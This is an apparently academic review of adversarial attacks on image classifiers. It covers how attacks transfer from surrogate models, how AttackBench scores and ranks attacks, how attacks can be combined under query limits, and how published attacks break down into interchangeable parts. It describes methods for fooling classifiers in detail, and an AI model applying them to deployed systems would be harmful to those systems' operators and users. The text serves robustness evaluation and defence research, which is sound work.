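Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, call the substitute model in a transfer attack a surrogate. They describe white-box and transfer attacks as one optimisation problem:

maximise A(x*, y, κ) subject to x* ∈ Φ(x).

Φ(x) is the set of versions of x that satisfy both the admissibility and distance constraints, and A measures how well x* serves the attacker. The attacker's knowledge κ has four parts: the training data, the features (here, pixels), the learning algorithm and the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker guesses the unknown parts, for example by training a surrogate model on similar data. The framework also covers poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data.

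For a small ℓ2 perturbation, the linear approximation predicts how well an attack transfers. The attacker takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, v̂. If v is the target's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · (v̂·v) / ‖v̂‖₂ = ε · S · R,

where S = ‖v‖₂ and R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has R = 1. On the two-pixel target, S is 5 and the white-box attack needs a perturbation of length 0.1. A surrogate with the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ has R = 0.96, and a step along its gradient needs a length of about 0.104. With the surrogate score 4x₁ + 3x₂, R is only 0.28 and the length rises to 0.357.

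S and R are two of the three measures that Demontis and colleagues propose. The third, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples of data. If V is large, the attack may settle on a peak in the loss that exists only for that surrogate.

They tested the measures on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. The targets and surrogates included linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a more and a less regularised version, and random forests of different depths. The attackers trained surrogates on 5,900 images that the target had never seen and made no queries. The results matched the theory:

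- Within each learning algorithm they could attack with gradients, the more strongly regularised target had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. S isn't comparable between algorithms. The logistic model with the largest S wasn't the most vulnerable model.
- Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced perturbations closer to the white-box ones, and came closer to the white-box error rate.
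- Simpler surrogates had lower V and transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data.

Experiments on Android malware gave the same main results. One difference was that random forests were much more robust on malware than on digits. Random forests have no gradient to follow, but on digits, small ℓ2 perturbations crafted on other models fooled them easily. For example, one tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On malware, the attack could change only a few features, too few to mislead most of the trees.

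Transfer also depends on how far an attack goes past the surrogate's boundary. Demontis and colleagues maximise the loss within a budget because confident errors transfer better. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary can undo it. This was one of the problems with the original test of JPEG compression, listed in the table of failures. The test used DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, to compute perturbations on the undefended model.

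These experiments used much smaller models than current image classifiers, and an attacker without access to the target can't measure R. The advice to use a simple surrogate also may not apply to defended targets. *RobustBlack* found that building the attack on a defended surrogate raised success against defended models by up to 6.42%, but lowered it against ordinary ones.

### Why comparisons usually give the attacker full access

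White-box comparisons assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Demontis and colleagues argue that this assumption gives a worst-case evaluation. It also spares the defender from guessing what an attacker might learn later. The assumption looks unrealistic for the many online services that keep their models secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, but argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

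The reply holds only if the white-box attack works. As Uesato and colleagues point out, any real attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and masking can make that bound very loose. The 95% accuracy first measured for defensive distillation, for example, came from a white-box attack. Demontis and colleagues describe the white-box result as an empirical upper bound on the damage, which would be true only of a perfect attack.

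Worst-case accuracy also doesn't show how much protection a service gets from keeping its weights secret. The denoising network kept 75% accuracy when attackers used the undefended classifier as a surrogate, and 0% when they had the whole model. The 75% figure holds only until someone finds a better surrogate or obtains the weights.

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attack's computing effort, because a model doesn't become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is a reason not to use a cap such as the 2,000 queries in *AttackBench* when estimating a model's robustness. The cap does make sense for choosing between attacks, since an attack that gets the same result with fewer queries is more useful.

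## Which attacks succeed most, measured on equal terms

A query limit makes a comparison of attacks fairer, but the ranking also depends on how success is measured. The two usual measures, success rate at one budget and median perturbation size, can each rank the wrong attack higher.

### Success rates and medians

Let d_a(x) be the size of the perturbation that attack a finds for image x. It is 0 if the model already misclassifies x, and infinite if the attack fails. On n images, the success rate at budget ε is

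S_a(ε) = (number of images with d_a(x) ≤ ε) / n.

Suppose attack P finds perturbations of size 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9 on five images, while attack R finds one of size 2 on every image. P succeeds on 60% of the images at a budget of either 1 or 2, while R succeeds on none at a budget of 1 and all of them at 2. P is better by median size, with 1 against R's 2, and its median would still be 1 if it found no adversarial perturbation for the last two images.

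Removing the perturbation budget doesn't help compare attacks, because an attack can then change the image beyond recognition and almost every working attack succeeds. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for both DDN and DeepFool with no limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 size, even though DeepFool's perturbations were generally much larger.

They also object that neither figure shows how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier. A median of 0.5 is excellent if nothing smaller would work, but poor if 0.1 would have been enough.

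### The robustness curve, the attack frontier and the optimality score

A robustness curve covers all budgets at once. For attack a, it is

ρ_a(ε) = 1 − S_a(ε),

the share of images the model still classifies correctly at budget ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, ρ(0), and falls as the budget grows. A lower curve means a stronger attack, so the area under the curve up to some endpoint ε₀ is a natural summary:

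U_a = ∫₀^ε₀ ρ_a(ε) dε.

Each image counts towards the curve until ε reaches d_a(x), so the area is the average perturbation size over all n images, with each size capped at ε₀.

Areas for different models aren't comparable, because a less accurate model starts with a lower curve. Cinà and colleagues deal with this by measuring each attack against the best result that any attack achieved on the same model. For each image, they take the smallest size in the whole pool of attacks:

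d*(x) = minₐ d_a(x).

The robustness curve for these sizes is the attack frontier. Its endpoint ε₀ is the largest d*(x), the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With U* for the area under the frontier, the optimality score of attack a is

score = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − U_a) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − U*).

The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded within ε₀. The score is thus the area the attack removes, divided by the area the frontier removes. An equivalent formula is easier to use by hand. Summing over the images that the model classifies correctly to begin with,

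score = Σ max(ε₀ − d_a(x), 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*(x)).

Here are two attacks on four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Attack B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Frontier | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The frontier ends at ε₀ = 3, so its sum is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. The sums for A and B are 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3 and 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, so each attack scores 3/4. Running both and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image gives the frontier, which scores 1. A and B have the same median, 2.5, and the same success rate at every budget, so their separate curves don't show that they work well together.

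The score doesn't depend on how far a perturbation exceeds the endpoint. Attack A needs size 4 on the last image, but it would still score 0.75 if it needed size 400 or failed there. Images whose frontier size equals ε₀ add nothing to either sum, so the hardest image doesn't affect the score.

However, that image sets the endpoint, so a single very hard image can push every score towards 1. Suppose the sizes for image 4 were 40 for A and 30 for B. The endpoint would be 30, and the scores would rise to 84/85 (0.99) for A and 83/85 (0.98) for B. Yet A's perturbation on image 2 would still be twice as large as B's. A score of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are within 2% of the smallest known ones.

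### How AttackBench puts attacks on equal terms

AttackBench averages this score over several models and ranks the attacks separately for each norm. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations, counting the same code separately for each norm. They took the code from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors, and kept the default settings with few exceptions.

The nine target models are:

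- For CIFAR-10, an undefended network, a network with a certified defence, two adversarially trained networks, and a k-winners-take-all network, whose irregular loss masks its gradients.
- For ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

The attacks ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper around the model returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make further progress.

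Fixed-budget attacks don't look for small perturbations on their own, so Cinà and colleagues run each one at about ten budgets per image and divide the queries among those budgets. They choose the budgets by a line search that starts at 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. The search doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one budget has failed and another has worked, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them.

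For example, suppose PGD fails at 1/255 and 2/255 but succeeds at 4/255. The remaining seven of its ten runs can narrow the range between failure and success from two brightness levels to 1/64 of a level. However, each run gets only about 200 queries, or 100 steps, whereas a minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 on a single search.

The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its own breakdown adds up to 650. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, which makes 510 experiments. For ImageNet, they dropped many implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and ran 35 on four models, which makes 140. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, since none of them is calculated from the total.

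### The leading and trailing attacks

The table gives average scores in per cent. For the leading attacks, it uses the best implementation of each.

| Norm | Leading on CIFAR-10 | Leading on ImageNet | Trailing on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 | PGD 66.7, PDPGD 39.3 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 | one-step gradient attack 28.0, APGD in the library ART 25.6 |
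| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 | DeepFool in ART 32.3, BIM in ART 22.6 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 | FGSM 62.9, DeepFool 46.8 |

Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. VFGA is a randomised attack that changes few pixels.

No family of attacks is best under every norm. The minimum-norm attack σ-zero leads clearly under ℓ0, though only six implementations were compared there. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the top four are all fixed-budget attacks: both versions of APGD, plus BIM and PGD. They lead on a measure that rewards small perturbations, even though the line search leaves them only about a tenth of the queries for each budget. The top attacks are close under ℓ1 and ℓ2, where the best three on CIFAR-10 are within three points of one another.

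Some attacks use far fewer queries than the limit allows. FGSM used about 60 queries per image under ℓ∞, including those for the line search, compared with about 1,200 for targeted APGD. It still scored 62.9%, so it suits an attacker who can't make many queries. VFGA used about 400 queries on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it succeeded on only 63.6% of images, even with no limit on the number of pixels it could change.

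#### One model can decide a rank

FAB isn't among the top five attacks under any norm, yet it nearly matched the leaders on most CIFAR-10 models. Under ℓ∞, the AdvLib implementation scored 97.7%, 96.6%, 98.4% and 98.4% on four of the five models. It scored 0.6% on the fifth, a k-winners-take-all network, which lowers its average from 97.8% to 78.3%.

FAB found adversarial examples for 99.9% of the images on that network, but almost all of them lay beyond the frontier's endpoint. This is probably because FAB approximates the decision boundary as flat, which works badly when the loss is so irregular. DeepFool, which makes the same approximation, scored 0.9% there. FAB is still a reasonable choice for testing an ordinary adversarially trained model, despite its average.

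ALMA's scores varied in the same way under ℓ2. It scored 98.4%, the highest of any implementation, on the adversarially trained network with the most training data, but 37.6% on the k-winners-take-all network. Scores on ImageNet are higher partly because none of the four ImageNet models was designed to mask gradients. The smaller pool of attacks may also raise scores, because fewer attacks produce a looser frontier, which is easier to match.

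#### Running times

Some leading attacks look slow for reasons largely unrelated to their design. In AttackBench's ℓ∞ runs on CIFAR-10, APGD took 712 seconds and PDPGD took 285. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, APGD took 10.0 seconds and PDPGD took 12.4.

The difference probably comes from processing images in batches. A line search soon needs a different budget for each image in a batch, and AdvLib was the only library whose fixed-budget attacks allowed this. Its version of PGD took 282 seconds, about as long as PDPGD. Running times can therefore reflect differences between the libraries rather than between the attacks.

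### How much depends on the code

The ℓ1 version of APGD scored 25.6% on CIFAR-10 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), against 90.9% in its inventors' code. ART's version uses five random starts at each budget instead of one, which leaves too few queries for the line search. If each start takes 200 queries, five take 1,000, so 2,000 queries cover only two budgets. Under ℓ1, the search would try budgets of 10 and then 5 before stopping, even if an image needs only a perturbation of size 1.

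The restarts may not explain the whole gap. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's APGD scored 12% under ℓ1, while the original scored 96%. Under ℓ2, ART's version scored 95.8%, presumably with the same five starts, close to the original's 97.9%.

A later summary by Cinà and colleagues attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib's version. But that version averages about 81% across the individual models in the longer paper, which suggests the 90.9% came from the original code.

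An attack's original code doesn't always score highest. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original maximised cross-entropy and AdvLib the difference-of-logits ratio. However, the loss alone seems unlikely to account for a gap of almost 60 points, because the original code scored 92.9% and 97.5% under the same norms on CIFAR-10.

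Smaller differences in code also affect how many queries an attack needs. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, although one backward pass could give the gradient of the difference. Each step then takes three queries instead of two, so a limit of 2,000 queries allows about 667 steps instead of 1,000.

Default settings matter too. Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 steps by default, so the first checkpoint comes after two or three steps. It offers APGD only for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

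Some code failed outright:

- The original version of BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary, crashes if it can't find such a starting point for every image in a batch.
- One library's DeepFool crashes on images with certain labels.
- Another library's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during the projection step.

#### Failed runs with high scores

A few scores near the bottom of the rankings don't fit the formula. Under ℓ∞ on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. Its recorded success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. By the formula it should score 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it at 66%, above FGSM's 56.2% on the same network.

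Other failed runs have scores near 60%, while some have scores near 0, so the calculation may not have treated all failures alike. BB's average under ℓ1 is also doubtful, because the main table gives 38% but the scores for the five models average about 24%. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so an error in how failures were scored would hardly change their results. Scores in the lower half of the table need checking against the success rate and the number of queries used.

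### Combining attacks under a query limit

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. An evaluator can run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack does this at one fixed perturbation budget, using the same four attacks regardless of the model or the number of queries available.

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) instead choose the combination by its optimality score. Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it considers giving some attack more queries and calculates

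gain = (new score − old score) / (number of extra queries).

It makes the change with the largest gain and repeats until the queries run out or no change helps. In the four-image example, suppose each attack takes 100 queries and the pool also contains an exact copy of A. A, B and the copy each score 0.75 alone. Once the algorithm has chosen A, adding B raises the combined score by 0.25, but adding the copy doesn't raise it at all. This greedy method isn't guaranteed to find the best combination, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

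The pool contained PDPGD, PDGD (a related method without the proximal step), FMN, APGD-min, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero, each under the norms it supports. Many of these attacks could restart from five random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of runs with total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger combination contains the smaller ones.

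The tests covered 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The algorithm chose its attacks using 17 of these models, and the other 13 were held out to test the attacks on unfamiliar defences. The average scores on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of attacks didn't depend much on which models were used.

The selected attacks varied by norm. Under ℓ0, σ-zero, including its restarts and targeted runs, received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries. The ℓ1 combination relied mainly on APGD-min. Under ℓ2, the algorithm selected ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min but never DDN, which tied for first place in AttackBench on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different models, but the result also illustrates that the best single attack can be a poor addition to a group, since other attacks may already succeed on the same images.

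### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack on the optimality score over the whole curve and on accuracy at the standard reference budget for each norm, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The table covers the 13 test models and the 12,000-query combination. AutoAttack's mean scores are calculated from its scores on the individual models.

| Norm | Mean score, AutoAttack | Mean score, combination | Models where the combination's score is at least as high | Models where it leaves accuracy no higher at the reference budget | Mean change in accuracy against AutoAttack |
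|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 | +0.2 points |

The advantage is clearest under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference budget on all 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model whose accuracy fell to 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination. The number of queries matters more under ℓ1, where the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 8 of the 13 models. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, but the 12,000-query combination scored between 98.1% and 99.8% under ℓ0.

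#### What interpolation does to the scores

AutoAttack reports accuracy at one budget, so it doesn't produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Nine budgets came from percentiles of the frontier's perturbation sizes, and the tenth was the reference budget.

The true curve can be well above or below such a line. Suppose AutoAttack leaves 20% of images correctly classified at a budget of 1 and none at a budget of 3. The line gives 10% at a budget of 2. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is if it can fool all the remaining images at 1.1, and stronger if it can fool none of them until 2.9. The combinations don't have this error because their attacks return a perturbation size for every image.

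This uncertainty matters most under ℓ∞, where the mean scores differ by only about 0.3 points. At the reference budget, which needs no interpolation, the combination matches or beats AutoAttack on 5 models instead of 10. Interpolation may explain the drop, but the algorithm also chose attacks for their performance over the whole curve, so they may be weaker at one particular budget. The results can't separate these explanations or establish a winner under ℓ∞, and the average difference in accuracy is only 0.2 points. The ℓ2 result is much more secure because both comparisons support it.

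AutoAttack is at another disadvantage in the scores because the frontier is built only from the pool of attacks that supplied the combinations. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in that pool, the frontier doesn't change. This must have happened on some models under ℓ∞. For example, on one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 32.2% of images correctly classified at the reference budget, while the combination left 33.1%.

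#### Queries used

AutoAttack stops querying the model on an image once it has fooled it, so it uses more queries on average when the model remains more accurate. On the test models, its average ranged from 192 queries per image, where it reduced accuracy to zero, to 7,006, where 71.1% of images were still classified correctly. A combination uses its full limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries on every image. At a single budget, AutoAttack therefore used fewer queries than the 12,000-query combination on every test model. The comparison changes for a whole curve, because AutoAttack needs a separate evaluation at each budget.

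Because the combinations are nested, extra queries can lower a robustness curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues use this to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they discard the new one. They can safely predict that its curve would still be lower after 12,000 queries. This doesn't prove that the established defence is truly more robust, because a better attack might lower its curve too.

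### How far the rankings can be trusted

An attack's optimality score depends on the pool of attacks it is compared with, so adding an attack to the pool can lower the scores of the others. In the four-image example, suppose a third attack finds a perturbation of size 1 on image 3. The frontier becomes 1, 1, 1, 3, its sum rises from 4 to 6, and attack A's score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Scores from AttackBench and from Scionis and colleagues therefore don't belong in one ranking, because the two studies used different pools and different models.

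AttackBench stores the perturbation sizes from every run, so its maintainers can recalculate all the scores when someone submits a new attack. A score copied from the 2025 paper may already differ from the current leaderboard. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have since turned the framework into a Python package, described in *AttackBenchLib*.

The frontier can also be higher than the true minimum. On the small networks where exact solvers could compute that minimum, the best of several attacks still found perturbations 2% to 5% too large on average. Nobody knows the gap for the networks in these benchmarks. If every attack in the pool misses the same small perturbations, the frontier is too high but all the scores still look good. Gradient masking can cause this, and Scionis and colleagues accept that their combinations don't faithfully evaluate defences that rely on it.

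Neither pool includes a search attack with its own score, as Square Attack appears only as part of AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues plan to add attacks that don't use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues note that their method needs only a perturbation size for each image, however that size is obtained.

A fair query limit would be harder to choose. AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries would give Square Attack about 200 at each of ten budgets. In experiments by Krone and colleagues, the attack averaged 147 queries against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. It would probably need many more at the smaller budgets that decide the score, so it could rank low even if it eventually found perturbations as small as those of the gradient attacks.

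## Which parts of an attack account for its success

Ranking whole attacks doesn't show why one does better than another. APGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, differ in their loss, their optimiser and how they keep pixels between 0 and 1, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. To separate the effects, Sheatsley and colleagues split eight published attacks into their components, recombined these in every possible way and compared the results.

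### Surfaces and travelers

They divide an attack into two layers. The surface turns the model's derivatives at the current image into a direction, and the traveler moves the image. Each layer has three exchangeable parts:

| Part | Options | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (surface) | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, none | cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | none |
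| Saliency map (surface) | JSMA's, DeepFool's, none | none | none | DeepFool's |
| Norm (surface) | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Random start (traveler) | yes, no | yes | no | no |
| Change of variables (traveler) | yes, no | no | yes | no |
| Optimiser (traveler) | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's, FAB's | plain | Adam | plain |

Without a loss function, the surface uses the true class's logit. A saliency map combines the derivatives of several logits into one value per pixel. JSMA, an ℓ0 attack, uses such a map to pick the most influential pixel at each step. The change of variables is Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution.

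Every surface starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel value. In the two-pixel classifier, the logits are 4x₁ for A and 3x₂ for B, so the rows of the table are (4, 0) and (0, 3). At the image (0.5, 0.5), the three attacks use them as follows:

- PGD's cross-entropy gives the rows weights of −0.38 and 0.38, which makes (−1.5, 1.1). The ℓ∞ layer keeps only the signs, (−1, +1). After a random start, the traveler repeats plain steps in the current direction.
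- The Carlini–Wagner loss has the gradient c·(4, −3) here, because its distance term is flat at the original image. The ℓ2 layer rescales this to (0.8, −0.6). The traveler goes the opposite way, using Adam on the substituted variable w.
- DeepFool's map finds the nearest boundary and the move that reaches it, (−0.08, 0.06). The ℓ2 layer rescales this to (−0.8, 0.6), and the traveler takes plain steps.

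Rescaling changes DeepFool. The original attack reaches this boundary in one step because the map gives both the direction and the correct length of the step. The ℓ2 layer, as written, discards the length, so the rebuilt attack takes steps of a fixed size. The printed formula for the map also lacks an absolute value. Used as printed, it would darken both pixels and leave the score at 0.36.

JSMA's map has a different weakness, which is that it can assign zero to pixels that would help the attacker. A pixel gets a non-zero value only if changing it moves the true class's logit one way and the sum of the other logits the opposite way. In the two-pixel classifier, the first pixel affects only A and the second only B, so both values are zero and JSMA changes neither pixel. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but some of their useful pixels can still get a zero.

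The options combine to give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm. Eight of them were already published (BIM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB and two versions of APGD), and the other 568 are new.

Sheatsley and colleagues had to change some of the eight attacks to fit the scheme. They fixed the Carlini–Wagner constant c at 1, because searching for it would have made the attack far slower than the rest. They also removed FAB's pull towards the original image, keeping only the backward step it takes after a success. This change to FAB probably explains why its curve almost coincides with DeepFool's on MNIST.

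Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, had already proposed building attacks from parts, but they vary mainly the attacker's goal. They describe an attack as an optimisation problem plus a method for solving it. The problem combines three measures: how well the output matches what the attacker wants, how noticeable the perturbation is, and how many images one perturbation must work on. A typical combination is

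minimise (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, kᵢ) + γ‖δ‖ₚ,

where the sum runs over N images, kᵢ is the output the attacker wants for image i, and γ weights the perturbation's size.

Under the three-constraint definition, swapping one of these measures for another changes the distance constraint or the target behaviour, which creates a new task. Sheatsley and colleagues fix the target behaviour as any misclassification and mostly vary the search.

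Assion and colleagues demonstrated their idea on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They took a published attack and replaced its target with one in which pedestrians look larger. In another version, they replaced the ℓ∞ norm with a measure of how unevenly the attack shifts neighbouring pixels. They showed a few sample results and didn't rank the attacks.

### Adding computing time to perturbation size

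Sheatsley and colleagues argue that an attack that takes days is of little use in real time, so they define the cost of an adversarial example as

‖δ‖ₚ + θ·T,

where T is the computing time and θ the weight on it. They let θ run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Suppose one attack has a perturbation of size 0.10 and a time of 0.05, and another has 0.06 and 0.15. The second is cheaper when θ is below 0.4, and the first is cheaper above that.

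Time counts heavily against attacks that need the gradient of every logit, such as DeepFool and JSMA.

The weakness of this cost is that it adds two quantities with different units. Sheatsley and colleagues describe θ = 2 as an attacker who values speed twice as much as a small perturbation, but measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would make time count one-sixtieth as much. A faster processor would also change the balance between time and perturbation size. The attacks' times are at least comparable with one another, because all 576 attacks run in the same software.

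The Pareto Ensemble Attack is the lower envelope of all the attacks' accuracy curves. At each cost, it has the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves. It serves as the reference for ranking the attacks, each by the area between its own curve and the envelope.

The envelope is less demanding than the attack frontier in AttackBench because it takes the best attack for the whole set of images at each cost, while the frontier takes the best attack for each image. In the earlier four-image example, attacks A and B have identical curves, which coincide with the envelope. Each attack therefore looks perfect against the envelope but scores only 0.75 against the frontier.

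### How far the rankings carry over

Before using the envelope, Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks on MNIST by the perturbation size needed to bring accuracy below 1%. The sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Best published attack | Its size | Best new attack | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | JSMA | 0.17 | Adam with DLR | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | APGD's optimiser with DLR | 0.12 |
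| ℓ∞ | APGD with DLR | 0.24 | APGD's optimiser with cross-entropy and DeepFool's map | 0.22 |

Under ℓ2, 68 new attacks beat Carlini–Wagner, but this is less impressive because Carlini–Wagner was run without its search for c. PGD came 49th of the 192 ℓ∞ attacks, with a size of 0.29. Only about half of the 576 attacks brought accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB never did, even though they reduced accuracy steeply at very small sizes. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the 1% threshold is too crude, so they use the area instead.

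No attack matched the envelope at every cost. Sheatsley and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings by area were across settings. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and negative if one tends to reverse the other.

Rankings carried over fairly well within a norm but poorly between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ0, giving any weight to time changed the ranking considerably, while under ℓ∞ on MNIST, the same attacks did well at every θ.

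The dataset had an equally uneven effect. Under ℓ∞, the ranking on MNIST held almost perfectly on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format. The ranking on NSL-KDD, a network intrusion dataset, held almost perfectly on UNSW-NB15, another intrusion dataset. But no ranking carried over to CIFAR-10 under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of its images, which have 3,072 values each compared with 784 for MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 network also has about a dozen convolutional layers instead of two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the images from the network's.

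Adversarial training could even push the best attacks toward the bottom of the ranking. On MNIST under ℓ2, when the ranking ignored time, the ten best attacks on the normal model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of about 288, so choosing attacks by their success on the normal model would have been worse than choosing at random.

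### Testing one part against another

To find out which parts help, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 hypotheses of the form "Adam is better than plain gradient steps when the dataset is MNIST". For each one, they compared pairs of attacks using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is designed for matched pairs. The effect size is the share of pairs in which the attack using the first part came closer to the envelope. Because they ran so many tests, they required a p-value below 0.01/1,690, or about 6 in a million. Of the 1,690 hypotheses, 1,536 met this threshold.

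The table gives the results for models without adversarial training. The number of tests for each part follows from counting the possible pairings and conditions.

| Part | Tests | Significant | Which option won the significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 86 | 86 | leaving it out, 100% |
| Optimiser | 504 | 503 | Adam 50%, plain steps 33%, APGD's 16% |
| Random start | 86 | 83 | using it, 61% |
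| Norm of the step | 255 | 205 | ℓ∞ 79%, ℓ0 17%, ℓ2 4% |
| Saliency map | 255 | 187 | none, 70% |
| Loss | 504 | 472 | none 47%, cross-entropy 34%, Carlini–Wagner 18% |

Adam's 50% implies that it won nearly every test it took part in. Four optimisers form six pairs, and Adam is in only three of them, so it could win at most half of the tests. By the same reasoning, plain steps won nearly all their tests against the other two optimisers, and APGD's optimiser beat FAB's.

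The evidence against the change of variables is just as consistent. The 86 conditions include the attacks that use Adam and those that use the Carlini–Wagner loss, so the change of variables did worse even when combined with the components it was designed to work with. A likely reason is that MNIST digits have a black background, and black pixels barely change when w changes.

No significant test favored DLR, yet the best ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST both use it. A part can do badly on average across many combinations and still belong to the best one. The tests also use area as their measure, while the ranking uses the 1% threshold.

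DLR was also at a disadvantage on datasets with two classes. It needs at least three, so Sheatsley and colleagues replaced the third-highest logit in its denominator with the second-highest. The loss is then −1 whenever the model is right and 1 whenever it is wrong, so its gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it can't make progress. At least one of the datasets, a collection of phishing and legitimate websites, has only two classes.

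Adversarial training changed the effect size by at least 10 percentage points in only 334 of the 1,690 tests, but some changes were large. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy loss beat DLR loss in about 51% of pairs on the normal model and 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that attacks do well when they use the loss the defender trained against.

#### What 1,536 significant results are worth

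The tests are far from independent. The options allow 20 pairings, and Sheatsley and colleagues tested each under 84 to 86 overlapping conditions. Of these, 63 are cost settings (21 values of θ for each of three norms), and many differ from one another only by 0.1 in the weight on time. The 86 results against the change of variables are therefore a single comparison broken down by 86 overlapping conditions.

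The strict threshold guards against chance findings even when tests overlap, but it doesn't correct for dependence between the pairs within a test, which share parts, data and models. Ten trials on one network are also little evidence of how the result would vary on another. Even a tiny p-value can accompany a small advantage. Without the change of variables, cross-entropy's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner loss was statistically significant, but cross-entropy won in only 61% of pairs.

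For image classifiers, the choice of data is a more serious problem. Four of the seven datasets describe websites, network traffic or the memory of infected computers, using 41 to 58 features. If each dataset contributes equally, more than half of the evidence in every test that pools them comes from non-image data. CIFAR-10 is the only colour-image dataset, and the only one to which the rankings didn't carry over.

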